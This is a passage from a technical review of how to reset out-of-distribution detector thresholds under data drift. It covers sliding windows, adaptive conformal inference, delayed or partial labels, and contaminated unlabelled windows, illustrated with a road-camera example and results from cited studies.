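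Han, Huang and Wang prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is at most a constant and a logarithmic factor worse than the best trade-off between drift and noise that any window offers. The proof requires independent scores with continuous distributions, but no assumption about the form of the drift. When drift per step is at most $\Delta$, the best window in their analysis also scales as $\Delta^{-2/3}$. Unlike the conformal guarantee, theirs applies to the particular scores observed instead of an average over possible windows. But it doesn't guarantee a 5% false alarm rate, because even the best available window can give a poor threshold, as it does on the first morning of snow.

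The target coverage in the experiments was 90% of true values. The table shows the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points. The simulations had 1,000 periods, each with one to nine calibration points. The last column uses 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai from 2008 to 2023, grouped by week.

| Window (periods) | Simulation, no drift | Simulation, drift | Dubai sales |
|---|---|---|---|
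| 1 | 15.32 | 15.32 | 6.26 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.65 | 3.67 |
| 16 | 2.71 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| 64 | 1.33 | 2.81 | 3.18 |
| 256 | 0.69 | 4.41 | 4.12 |
| 1,024 | 0.48 | 7.24 | 4.46 |
| Adaptive | 0.50 | 3.28 | 3.44 |

The adaptive method never came first here, but it was always fairly close to the best fixed window. The longest window was best without drift but much worse than the adaptive method with drift, and an operator can't know beforehand whether the data will drift. On the Dubai data, though, a fixed 16-week window did better than the adaptive method. Someone with a year of labelled history could reasonably replay it to test different window lengths, then choose one and skip the adaptive method.

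### Weighting scores by age

The operator can reduce a score's weight gradually instead of dropping it at a fixed age. Barber and colleagues give a score that is $a$ inputs old the weight $\rho^a$, where $\rho$ is slightly below 1, and take a weighted quantile. They give the new input weight 1 and treat its score as infinite, which generalises the "+1" correction. With $\rho = 0.99$, a score from 100 inputs ago has 37% of the weight of a new one.

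They prove that the extra error above the target is at most a weighted average of how much each stored score's distribution differs from the current one. For gradual drift the bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the drift per input in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example with $\delta = 0.001$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0004, so with $\rho = 0.99$ the bound allows the false-alarm rate to exceed its target by up to 8 percentage points. The lag actually adds only about 1 point, so the bound is loose.

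In the simulation with gradual drift, these weights reduced the share of missed values from 16.2% to 11.2%, against a target of 10%. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, they reduced it from 14.8% to 11.0%. When the researchers shuffled the electricity data to remove the drift, the share was within one percentage point of the target both with and without the weights. The baseline weighted the whole history equally, so these results don't show that age weights beat a sliding window.

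For steady drift, there is little reason to expect exponential weights to do better than a plain window. Weights with $\rho = 0.99$ give an average age of 100 inputs and an effective sample size of $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho) = 199$, the same as a plain window of 199 scores. The two differ after a sudden change. When 100 new scores have arrived, the old ones still make up half of the window but only 37% of the exponential weight. After 199 new scores, the old ones have all left the window but still hold 14% of the exponential weight.

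Han, Huang and Wang compared age weights with windows, and the weights did poorly, but the comparison is hard to trust. On the Dubai data, a decay rate of 0.25 per week should put most of the weight on the latest week and behave much like a one-week window, so the error should be near 6.26. The reported error is 4.58, close to the 4.46 of the full history. Some of their tables also give the same decay rate for two columns.

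Very fast decay also shrinks the effective sample size, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that results become highly variable when that size is small. With a 5% target and $\rho$ below 0.95, the new input alone holds more than 5% of the total weight, so the threshold becomes infinite.

### Abrupt and seasonal change

Suppose snow raises vehicle scores by one standard deviation overnight, which increases the false alarm rate from 5% to 26%. After 19 confirmed snow images, a threshold set from a sliding window of 207 images still gives a false alarm rate of about 21%. After about 100 snow images, the rate is 9%. If the operator discards everything from before the snow, the first 19 snow images are enough to set a new threshold with an average false alarm rate of 5%. There is a 14% chance that its true rate is above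 10%, but it is still better than the threshold from the mixed window. The operator can then let the window grow back to its usual length.

This works only if the operator knows when the change happened. ADWIN can find the cut point from the confirmed ID scores, and the adaptive window can in effect do the same. For snow, a weather report may identify the change sooner than either. Cutting the window by mistake reduces precision for a while, so it makes sense to keep the old scores in case the earlier conditions return.

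When change is seasonal, the most recent data may not be the most relevant. At dusk, data from the previous dusk is more relevant than data from that afternoon, and in the first snow of December, data from last January may be more relevant than data from November. A detector can keep a separate window for each condition, such as day, night and snow, and use the threshold for the current condition. The conformal guarantee then holds within each group if the scores in that group are exchangeable. But each window needs its own labels, and the window for a condition that occurs twice a year fills slowly.

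Weights can also reflect similarity instead of age. To predict county votes in the 2020 American election, Barber and colleagues gave more weight to counties with similar demographics in 2016. For the camera, the operator could favour scores from images with similar light and temperature. Their theory requires the operator to fix the weights without looking at the scores, since otherwise the operator could tune them until the threshold looked right. Han, Huang and Wang leave open how to exploit seasonal patterns and stay safe when the assumed pattern is wrong.

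### When fresh data does harm

In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) tested whether a model's errors grow steadily with time since training, and whether a correction based on the latest data can only help, using predictions of whether people would click on advertisements. The study concerns probability calibration and did not set OOD thresholds. But its correction came from a window of recent labelled data, so the same problems could affect a threshold set that way.

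The data cover 40.4 million advertisements shown over ten days in 2014. Liu trained three models on five days of data and measured the average gap between predicted and observed click rates on each of the next four days. For the most stable model, a logistic regression, the gaps were 0.91, 1.16, 0.82 and 0.57 percentage points, with the smallest on the last day. With a training period one day later, the gaps followed a different pattern but again did not rise steadily.

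Before each test day, Liu corrected the predictions using the previous six hours of data. This reduced the error by 61% in the best case, but increased it in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the random seed, and more than doubled it in the worst case. A likely cause is that the last six hours of a day are an evening, and the next day can differ. In the worst case, the model predicted too few clicks that evening and too many the following day, so the correction raised predictions that were already too high. Too little data is an unlikely cause, as each correction used at least 600,000 examples.

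Resetting the threshold from 12 hours of data did harm in 3 to 5 of 36 cases, compared with 13 to 17 for six hours on the same test days. With 24 hours, it did harm in 9 to 11. When Liu thinned the 12-hour data to the number of examples in a single hour, it kept 88% of its advantage over a one-hour window, so the range of hours mattered more than the number of examples.

The 12-hour figure comes from ten days of old advertising data with overlapping test periods, so there's no reason to copy it. The lesson for the road camera is that 200 vehicles from one evening are a worse basis for tomorrow's threshold than 200 spread over the whole day. The formula for $n^*$ misses this because it assumes that scores drift in one direction and have no daily cycle. Checking the new correction on the same recent data may not reveal the problem. Liu tried applying corrections only when the model's error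 in the recent window was above a limit, but this brought no benefit in the second training period.

### Retraining on a window

An operator who retrains the whole detector also has to choose between recent data and the full history. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on records of internet traffic and cloud servers. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies caught.

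One detector, a neural network trained to reconstruct the normal signal, did best when retrained on a window of recent data. On internet traffic, its F1 score was 0.37 without retraining, 0.42 with weekly retraining on the full history and 0.46 with weekly retraining on the window. On cloud servers, where retraining was daily, the corresponding scores were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.37. For another detector, based on unusual features in the signal's frequencies, using the window lowered the score on internet traffic from 0.25 to 0.19. The researchers suggest that this detector needs a long signal and loses information when older data is dropped.

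Some of these gains may come from resetting the threshold rather than from better models. For the neural network, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues set the threshold at the largest error in the training data, so each retraining also reset the threshold. A new threshold on the old model might have achieved part of the improvement with far less computation, but they did not test this. The rule also puts retraining on the full history at a disadvantage, because the largest error tends to increase as the dataset grows, which raises the threshold and makes the detector less sensitive.

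They also tried retraining only when a drift test raised an alarm. With the window, this gave F1 scores of 0.41 on internet traffic and 0.36 on cloud servers, compared with 0.46 and 0.37 for weekly retraining. The drift test may have missed some of the changes that mattered.

### What a new threshold leaves unchanged

Resetting the threshold doesn't change the ranking of inputs or the AUROC. (Liu's corrections work in a similar way and changed the AUROC by at most 0.0002.) It only lets the operator trade false alarms for misses. For example, with *Vmem-φ* (2026), an OOD detector for neural networks that compute with brief pulses, moving the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile of normal scores cut false alarms from 2.8% to 0.5%, but the share of sensor dropouts it caught fell from 100% to 0.8%. No setting worked well for another fault, in which the sensor's signals have the wrong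 sign. Even with 14.6% false alarms, the detector caught only 22% of cases.

Regular resets can hide a detector's failure. If ID scores move into the range of OOD scores, each reset brings the false alarm rate back to 5% while the miss rate rises, as in the earlier example, where it reached 56%. An operator who resets the threshold automatically therefore still needs to audit accepted inputs.

Resets also cause *decision churn*, measured as the share of a fixed set of inputs whose decisions change between two states of the system. The classifier still gives each image the same class. A reset changes only the decisions for inputs with scores between the old and new thresholds, all in the same direction. Some of this churn is intended. For example, if every score has risen by 0.5, the new threshold accepts the 7.6% of vehicles that the old one had begun to flag by mistake.

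Even without drift, sampling noise makes two thresholds from separate windows of 50 scores disagree on about 3% of ID inputs on average. The disagreement falls to 1.7% for windows of 207 and 0.8% for windows of 1,000. When the detector flags only 5% of vehicles, reviewers can notice a 1.7% change, since they may see the same parked van accepted on Monday and flagged on Tuesday. The operator can prevent most of this by keeping the old threshold unless the new one differs by more than two standard errors, or about 0.3 for a window of 207. However, this rule leaves a real upward drift of just under 0.3 uncorrected, with a false alarm rate of almost 9%.

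## Correcting the threshold with labels that arrive later

A threshold set from a sliding window works only if the next inputs resemble the stored ones. An operator who keeps receiving labels can also use them to correct the threshold, raising it after each false alarm and lowering it slightly after each correct acceptance. Gibbs and Candès developed this idea for prediction intervals in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, and their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), works the same way for a detector.

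### One correction per label

1. Store scores from confirmed ID inputs, and start a working level $\alpha_1$ at the target false alarm rate $\alpha$.
2. Set the threshold at the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the stored scores. With a level below 0 the threshold is infinite and the detector flags nothing. With a level above 1 it flags everything.
3. When a reviewer confirms that an input is ID, record $e_t = 1$ if the detector flagged it and $e_t = 0$ if it didn't.
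4. Update the level, using a step size $\gamma$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.0095 and a correct acceptance raises it by 0.0005. One false alarm therefore cancels 19 correct acceptances, and the level holds steady on average only if the detector flags one ID input in 20.

In the earlier example of overnight snow, the false alarm rate jumps to 26%. If the stored scores all come from summer, the level has to fall to about 0.004 to bring the rate back to 5%, and it takes about 35 confirmed vehicles on average just to reach 0.01. Near 0.004 the steps are too large, because a single false alarm takes the level to −0.0055, and the detector then flags nothing, not even deer, until reviewers have confirmed 11 more vehicles. Refreshing the stored scores from a recent window helps, because the right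 level is then close to 0.05. Gibbs and Candès also recommend re-estimating the quantiles regularly.

### The long-run bound

The proof starts from the two extremes. If the level drops below 0, the detector flags nothing, so $e_t = 0$ and the level rises. If it climbs above 1, the detector flags everything and the level falls. No step is as large as $\gamma$, so the level always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ labels and rearranging gives

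$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The absolute value of the numerator is at most $\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma$, which is 0.96 here. After 10,000 labelled ID inputs, $\gamma T = 100$, so the gap is at most 0.0096 and the average false alarm rate is between 4.04% and 5.96%. This bound requires no assumptions about the data.

The bound on excess false alarms is much tighter than this. Its numerator is never above $\alpha_1 + \gamma = 0.06$, so however long the stream, the detector can raise at most six more false alarms than 5% of the labelled ID inputs. The bound is looser for a detector that flags too few inputs. After 1,000 labels it allows a gap of 9.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 5% target itself. At 50 confirmed vehicles a day, collecting 10,000 labels takes 200 days.

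### How a correct average can mislead

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee, because it holds only on average over the stream. For example, a detector that flags every vehicle on one day in 20 and nothing on the other 19 has an average false alarm rate of 5%, but it misses every deer on those 19 days.

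ACI can behave rather like this if the step size is too large. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 lowers the bound after 10,000 labels from 0.0096 to 0.0002, and the bound would hold even if the scores were random numbers. But a false alarm at a level of 0.3 then lowers the level to −0.65, and the detector flags nothing for the next 13 confirmed vehicles.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) identifies bad periods by measuring the largest gap between the actual and target error rates over any run of 100 or 250 consecutive inputs. If the detector flags 20% of 250 vehicles in a snowy week, that run is 15 points above the 5% target, but it raises the average over 10,000 vehicles by less than 0.4 points. Some bad runs will occur by chance, since even with a perfect threshold the false alarm rate over 100 inputs has a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

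Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with a target error rate of 10% and averaged the errors over two-year periods. To allow for chance, they compared these averages with simulated coin tosses. ACI stayed within the range of the coin tosses. A version with a fixed level went outside it on several stocks, and failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The test was convenient for ACI because the true value for every prediction arrives the next day.

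### Choosing the step size

A larger $\gamma$ follows drift faster but makes the level noisier. Even without drift and with perfectly estimated quantiles, $\gamma = 0.01$ gives the level a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. With $\gamma = 0.001$ this falls to 0.5 points, but the bound after 10,000 labels is 9.5 points. In the analysis by Gibbs and Candès, the best $\gamma$ is proportional to the square root of how far the ideal level moves between inputs, but the operator doesn't know that distance. They used $\gamma = 0.005$ in their experiments because it kept the level fairly stable while still adapting.

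A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), tunes $\gamma$ as the data arrive. It guarantees a limit on *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, over every stretch of a given length. This suits drifting data better than a guarantee about the average over the whole stream, although the best fixed choice for a stretch can still be poor if conditions change partway through.

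### When labels are late

ACI as described needs each label before the next decision. If the label comes $\tau$ inputs later, El Halabi and Brandt use it to correct the level from $\tau$ inputs earlier:

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

This amounts to running $\tau$ separate copies of ACI in rotation. With a delay of 50, inputs 1, 51, 101 and so on share one level, so each level gets only one label in 50. The bound after 10,000 labels grows from 0.0096 to 0.48, which is too loose to be of much use to the operator.

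*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) instead keeps one level and corrects it as each label arrives. If labels can be up to $D$ rounds late, the step-size terms in its guarantee grow by a factor of $D$. In practice, the corrections can overshoot. Suppose reviewers label 50 vehicles every night, and on the first day of snow 13 of them are false alarms. That night's corrections lower the level from 0.05 to −0.055, and the detector flags nothing for the next three days. An operator with 50 new scores would do better to set the threshold directly from them, because ACI uses only whether a score was above or below the threshold, not by how much.

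A delay matters more when conditions change quickly. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay $\tau$ by the *memory length* $L$, the time over which the correlation between errors falls to 37%. The correlation that remains when the label arrives is $e^{-\tau/L}$. If the weather gives a memory length of three days, this correlation is 0.72 after a one-day delay and practically zero after a month. In their simulations, the ratio $\tau/L$ explained performance well when errors followed a simple process with steadily fading correlation. It was less useful when the process switched between distinct regimes, which is probably closer to how snow comes and goes.

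Some labels may never arrive. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents a method that keeps the long-run guarantee when feedback is only occasional. The effect on a detector, though, depends heavily on which labels are missing.

### When reviewers see only the flags

If reviewers check only flagged inputs, every ID input they confirm is a false alarm, so ACI only lowers its level. Starting from 0.05, six false alarms take the level below zero. The detector then stops flagging inputs, so reviewers have nothing more to label and the system never recovers.

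Random audits of accepted inputs solve this if each correct acceptance that reviewers find gets the $1/p$ weight described earlier. With an audit probability of $p = 0.1$, each one raises the level by 0.005 instead of 0.0005, while a false alarm still lowers it by 0.0095. On average, the level moves as it would with complete labels, but it is noisier.

Estimating misses is much harder. Suppose the detector has accepted 10,000 inputs, of which 20, or 0.2%, are OOD. Reviewers audit 100 of them at random, so each miss they find counts as 100. On average they find 0.2 misses, which gives the correct estimate of 20. But they have an 82% chance of finding none and estimating 0, and a 16% chance of finding one and estimating 100. Finding none is consistent with an OOD share of up to about 3%, or 300 misses. They would need about 1,500 audits to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

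Real misses are so rare that reviewer mistakes can outnumber them. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of vehicles as unknown, 100 audits produce an average of one false miss and only 0.2 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every reported miss.

The operator can audit a larger share of the inputs just below the threshold, where misses are often more common, as long as each miss found is still weighted by one divided by the probability of auditing that input. Suppose the 1,000 accepted inputs with the highest scores contain 15 of the 20 misses. The table compares three ways to allocate 100 audits.

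| Audits in the top 1,000 | Audits in the other 9,000 | Misses found on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.20 | 44 |
| 37 | 63 | 0.59 | 33 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.21 | 49 |

Using 80 audits near the threshold finds the most misses, which helps show what they look like. But it worsens the estimate of total misses, because each miss found among the other 9,000 inputs then counts as 450 misses. A new kind of animal with very low scores would make this plan even worse.

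Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that must either make a decision or ask for the label, and never learns whether its decisions were right. The system asks at random and uses each label to evaluate every candidate threshold at once. For a stream of $T$ inputs, it asks about a share $T^{-1/3}$ of them, or 464 out of 10,000. The average coverage can fall short of its target by an amount of the same order, which shrinks much more slowly than ACI's bound as $T$ grows. The paper proves that choosing adaptively when to ask brings no improvement in the worst case, although it may help if the data have a pattern to exploit.

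*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a setting where the true label appears only if the system's set of possible answers contains it, which is nearly the opposite of reviewing only flagged inputs. Unlike earlier methods for such feedback, its method does not assume independent data from a fixed distribution.

### Bounding the miss rate

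ACI controls the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. Vishwakarma and colleagues instead keep the miss rate, which they call FPR, below 5% and accept as many ID inputs as that limit allows. If ID scores drift towards OOD scores, as in the earlier example, keeping misses at 5% means flagging 56% of vehicles.

The system begins by flagging everything. Reviewers label every flagged input and audit 20% of the accepted ones. After each input, the system picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate plus a safety margin $\psi$ is at most 5%. The margin in the experiments is

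$$\psi = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}\left(\log\log(0.75\,cN) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}, \qquad c = 1 - \beta + \frac{\beta}{p^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of OOD inputs that reviewers have found, $\beta$ is the share of them found by audits, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, set to 0.2. The formula is based on the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays over unlimited time. The confidence interval holds for all times together, so the system can safely check it after every input. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a single check, at a time fixed in advance.

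However, Vishwakarma and colleagues chose these constants by simulating coin tosses. The margin in their proof has larger constants, and with 1,000 candidate thresholds it would need about 17,000 OOD inputs to shrink to 5 points, while the tuned margin would need about 330. The proof therefore doesn't cover the tuned margin, although it worked on the data in their experiments.

Their simulations measured how long the system takes to become useful:

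| OOD share of the stream | Inputs before the system can accept any | OOD inputs among them | Inputs until the miss rate is within 2 points of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 70,559 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 39,864 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 26,435 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 9,004 |

The system needs about 354 OOD inputs, regardless of what share of the data they make up. On a road with 10 OOD inputs a day, reviewers would have to look at every image for about five weeks to find that many.

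In these simulations, ID and OOD scores were about 2.9 standard deviations apart, so even the best threshold that misses 5% of OOD inputs flags 11% of ID inputs. If 20% of the stream is OOD, people review 28% of all inputs because they were flagged and another 14% as audits. An operator could lower the audit probability once the threshold has settled, but each miss found in an audit would then count for more and the margin would grow.

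### Detecting a change and restarting

When a new kind of OOD input raises the miss rate, older OOD inputs keep the estimated miss rate too low. Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the latest OOD inputs. It reports a change when the estimated miss rate *minus* the margin is above 5%, so it reacts only to changes for the worse.

After an alarm, the miss rate can stay too high until the old inputs have left the window. It is safer to empty the window and flag every input again. In the experiments, this immediately cut the miss rate to zero, but the system accepted no ID inputs until it had collected enough new OOD examples.

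Without a window, the system took longest to detect the change. A window of 5,000 OOD inputs detected it sooner but never got close to the best acceptance rate, because its margin can't shrink below about 1.5 points. Vishwakarma and colleagues preferred a window of 10,000, which lowers the minimum margin to about 1.1 points. On a quiet road with 10 OOD inputs a day, even the smaller window would cover more than a year, including every season.

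### Adapting the score as well

The OOD inputs that reviewers find can also improve the score. *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) trains a small two-layer network on the classifier's features to separate these inputs from stored ID training data. The system retrains the network after every 100 new OOD inputs at first, and less often later. It rejects a new score that accepts clearly fewer ID inputs than the old one. When it adopts a new score, it resets the threshold with the method above.

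The margin has to cover every score the system has used, so Yamada and colleagues raised its constant from 0.5 to 0.65. The system therefore needs about 70% more OOD inputs before it can accept anything. But when both methods started from the energy score and the OOD data didn't change, adapting the score eventually increased the share of ID inputs accepted by over 40% compared with adapting only the threshold, and the miss rate stayed below 5%. An ordinary two-class network trained on the labels also learned to separate ID from OOD inputs, but its miss rate went well above 5%, so the separate threshold step is necessary.

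Adapting the score can make detection temporarily worse when the OOD inputs change. In a test that switched from photographs of places to small images of other objects, the adapted score at first missed more OOD inputs than a fixed score did, because it had specialised in the old ones. It then recovered and again accepted more ID inputs. With smaller windows (the sizes tested were 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 inputs), the score recovered faster but accepted fewer ID inputs in the long run.

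Yamada and colleagues assume that reviewers make no mistakes, prove their guarantee only for OOD inputs that don't drift, and leave covariate drift for future work. Covariate drift could be a serious problem for the road camera. The stored ID data would show vehicles in summer, while the newly labelled OOD inputs would show animals in snow. The network could separate them most easily by recognising the snow, but it would then flag winter vehicles too. The check before each replacement uses the same summer data, so it wouldn't catch this. Adding the winter vehicles that reviewers confirm to the stored data should help, as long as these include audited vehicles as well as false alarms.

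## Recalibrating when the unlabelled window contains outliers

Labels are slow and expensive to get, so an operator may want to reset the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs. If the threshold is set at the 95% quantile of all recent scores, the detector flags 5% of all traffic. This equals the false alarm rate only if the window contains no OOD inputs.

Suppose the threshold flags the highest-scoring 5% of the window, and 3% of the inputs are animals that all score higher than every vehicle. The detector then flags all the animals, plus vehicles that make up 2% of the window. Vehicles are 97% of the inputs, so the false alarm rate is 2/97, or 2.1%. With 5% animals, there are no false alarms. With more than 5%, some animals score below the threshold and are missed. With 20%, the detector catches only a quarter of the animals.

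The next table uses the earlier example, where ID scores follow N(0,1) and OOD scores follow N(3,1). The right threshold is 1.645 in every row.

| OOD share of the window | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.65 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 3% | 1.96 | 2.5% | 15% |
| 5% | 2.26 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10% | 3.03 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 20% | 3.68 | 0.01% | 75% |

The threshold also becomes unstable. If a herd of deer raises the OOD share of the window from 0% to 5%, the detector changes its decision on 3.8% of vehicles, even though they look the same as before. And it becomes less sensitive to deer just after deer have appeared.

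Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general formula for this effect. If a reference set contains $n_0$ ID scores and $n_1$ OOD scores, then

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\left(1-\alpha-\bar F_1\right)$$

where $\bar F_1$ is the average share of those OOD scores at or below the threshold. With 970 vehicles, 30 animals and $\bar F_1 = 0$, the bound is again 2.1%. It rises above the 5% target only if more than 95% of the OOD scores fall below the threshold. Even then the excess is small. If the detector missed every animal, the flagged 5% of traffic would consist entirely of vehicles, and the false alarm rate would be 5/97, or 5.2%. So contamination mostly costs detections.

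Contamination can cause many missed detections when the target false alarm rate is low. Bashari and colleagues ran the nearest-neighbour score on six image problems with a target rate of 1%. With 1%, 3% and 5% contamination, the actual false alarm rates were 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. At 5% contamination, the detector would have caught almost twice as many OOD images with a clean reference set.

### Treating every change as drift

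Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, also reset a threshold without labels, but for data that have drifted and contain no OOD inputs. Their method, quantile thresholded confidence (QTC), is for *prediction sets*, which are lists of classes that should include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In their tests, lists built with a threshold set on ordinary photographs included the right class for only 64% of sketches of the same kinds of objects, and for 38% when a different method was used that makes the lists shorter.

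QTC measures how far the classifier's highest softmax probability has moved:

1. Find the confidence value that 10% of the new, unlabelled images fall below.
2. Find the share $\beta$ of the old images that fall below the same value. If the classifier has become less confident, $\beta$ is less than 10%, say 3%.
3. Set the threshold on the old labelled images with $\beta$ as the error target, so that the lists cover 97% of those images instead of 90%.

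The full method also estimates $\beta$ from the images the classifier is most confident about, and uses the smaller of the two estimates. It closed much of the gap on several altered versions of ImageNet, and nearly all of it in some cases. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that the method works in a simplified model with two features, but acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled data in general.

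OOD inputs bias QTC in the same way as they bias the plain quantile. Suppose nothing has drifted, but 5% of the new images are OOD and have lower confidence than all the others. Half of the bottom 10% are then ID images, so $\beta$ is 5/95, or 5.3%. QTC therefore makes the lists longer than necessary, as if the classifier had become less confident.

### Cleaning the window

Bashari and colleagues tried to remove the outliers in the image problems by deleting the highest scores before taking the quantile. This made the threshold too low, because some of the deleted scores came from ID images. With a 1% target, the false alarm rates were 1.7%, 2.7% and 3.6% at 1%, 3% and 5% contamination, even though the method was given the true contamination rate so that it deleted the right number of scores.

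Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, separates the benefit of such a filter from its cost. If the filter keeps a share $r_{\text{ID}}$ of the ID inputs and $r_{\text{OOD}}$ of the OOD inputs, the contamination rate changes from $\pi$ to

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi\, r_{\text{OOD}}}{(1-\pi)\,r_{\text{ID}} + \pi\, r_{\text{OOD}}}$$

A filter that keeps 95% of vehicles and 20% of animals reduces contamination from 3% to 0.65%, while a filter that keeps the same share of both leaves it at 3%.

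Filtering biases the threshold if the ID inputs it removes have different scores from those it keeps, which can happen even in a clean window. A filter based on the OOD score always has this problem, because it removes the highest-scoring ID inputs. On the road, a number-plate reader could remove the animals without using the OOD score, but it would also remove bicycles, which are ID. If bicycles tend to score high, the threshold would still be too low. Wang's analysis also assumes that future ID inputs follow the same distribution as the clean part of the window.

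A few labels prevent most of this damage. Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, in which a reviewer labels the inputs with the $m$ highest scores in the reference set. The operator deletes only the confirmed OOD inputs, then takes the usual conformal quantile of the remaining scores. With 50 labels and a 1% target, false alarm rates were 1.0%, 1.0% and 0.8% at the three contamination levels. At 3% contamination, the detector caught 52% more OOD images than with the uncleaned set, close to the 55% gain from a perfectly clean one. Labelling a random sample of 50 inputs instead did not work at this target, because a conformal threshold for 1% false alarms is infinite with fewer than 99 scores.

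In the N(0,1) and N(3,1) example, if a window of 1,000 inputs contains 30 animals, about 26 of the animals would be among the 50 highest scores. Deleting those 26 raises the false alarm rate from 2.5% to about 4.8% and lowers the miss rate from 15% to 9%. These rates are almost the same as those from a window with no animals.

Label-Trim's theory requires $m \le \alpha(n+1)$, so with 50 labels and a 5% target, the window must contain at least 999 inputs. The theory also assumes a fixed reference set without drift. An operator could use the method on a recent window while conditions are steady, but each reset would need new labels.

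### Correcting the quantile level

In a July 2026 preprint, Balachandran tries to handle drift and OOD inputs together without labels. The preprint is mainly about detectors whose memories fill up with wrong examples, but he also proposes a way to reset the threshold. He is an independent researcher and the only author, and no peer-reviewed version appears to have been published by early October 2026. He plans to release the code once a journal accepts the paper, so others can't yet rerun the experiments.

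The experiments cover 96 settings, each combining a network with ID and OOD data from images, text or scanned documents. OOD inputs make up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream and arrive either evenly mixed or in bursts. The 19.4% false alarm rate mentioned earlier for old thresholds, against a target of 10%, comes from these settings.

The 1.94 is weak evidence of what months of changing weather would do, because the "drift" here is the difference between the training and test parts of the datasets. Balachandran set the frozen thresholds on training data, whereas the standard procedure uses held-out data. When he set a threshold on held-out ID test data for comparison, the false alarm rate was 10.0%.

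His method, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), works as follows:

1. Give each score in the window a *conformal p-value*, which is roughly the share of old ID scores that are at least as high. Without drift or OOD inputs, half of the p-values should be above 0.5.
2. Estimate the contamination rate from the shortfall: $\hat\pi = 1 - \#\{p_i > 0.5\}/(0.5n)$. Add an allowance for chance to get an upper bound $\pi_{\text{up}}$.
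3. Set the threshold at the quantile level $1 - \alpha(1-\pi_{\text{up}}) + \varepsilon_n$ of the window, where $\varepsilon_n$ is a second allowance for chance.

For example, suppose 1,900 of 4,000 p-values are above 0.5, so the estimated share of outliers is 5%. With the method's confidence parameter at 0.05, the first allowance is 4.3 points, which makes $\pi_{\text{up}}$ 9.3%, and the second allowance is 2.2 points. For a 10% target, the level is $1 - 0.0907 + 0.0217 = 0.931$, so the detector flags the top 6.9% of the window.

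The guarantee comes from assuming the worst about the flagged inputs. Without the allowances, the detector flags a share $\alpha(1-\pi_{\text{up}})$ of traffic. Even if all of those inputs are ID,

$$\text{false alarm rate} \le \frac{\alpha(1-\pi_{\text{up}})}{1-\pi} \le \alpha$$

as long as $\pi_{\text{up}}$ really is at least $\pi$. This holds for any OOD scores, but it requires the window and the next inputs to come from the same mixture, so it fails on the first morning of snow.

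CDC sets the threshold higher than the plain quantile, which was already too high in the examples above. This prevents the small excess of false alarms that low-scoring OOD inputs can cause, which is at most 1.1 percentage points for a 10% target and 10% contamination. Most of the improvement under drift must therefore come from using current scores, which a plain quantile does too. Balachandran doesn't list the plain quantile among the methods he compares, so the experiments don't show what the correction adds.

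### What CDC costs

Balachandran evaluated CDC on 1,695 runs with at most 10% contamination, in which the frozen threshold had a false alarm rate of at least 12%. CDC's false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, against a target of 10%. But in the median run, CDC detected only about two-thirds as many OOD inputs as the threshold set on held-out test data. This ratio was 78% for large pre-trained image networks and 59% for text, and a repeat with new random seeds gave 63% overall.

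Some of this loss comes from mistaking drift for contamination. If vehicle scores rise by half a standard deviation, only 31% of their p-values are above 0.5, and CDC estimates that 38% of the window is OOD even though it contains no OOD inputs. This overestimate keeps false alarms low but increases misses.

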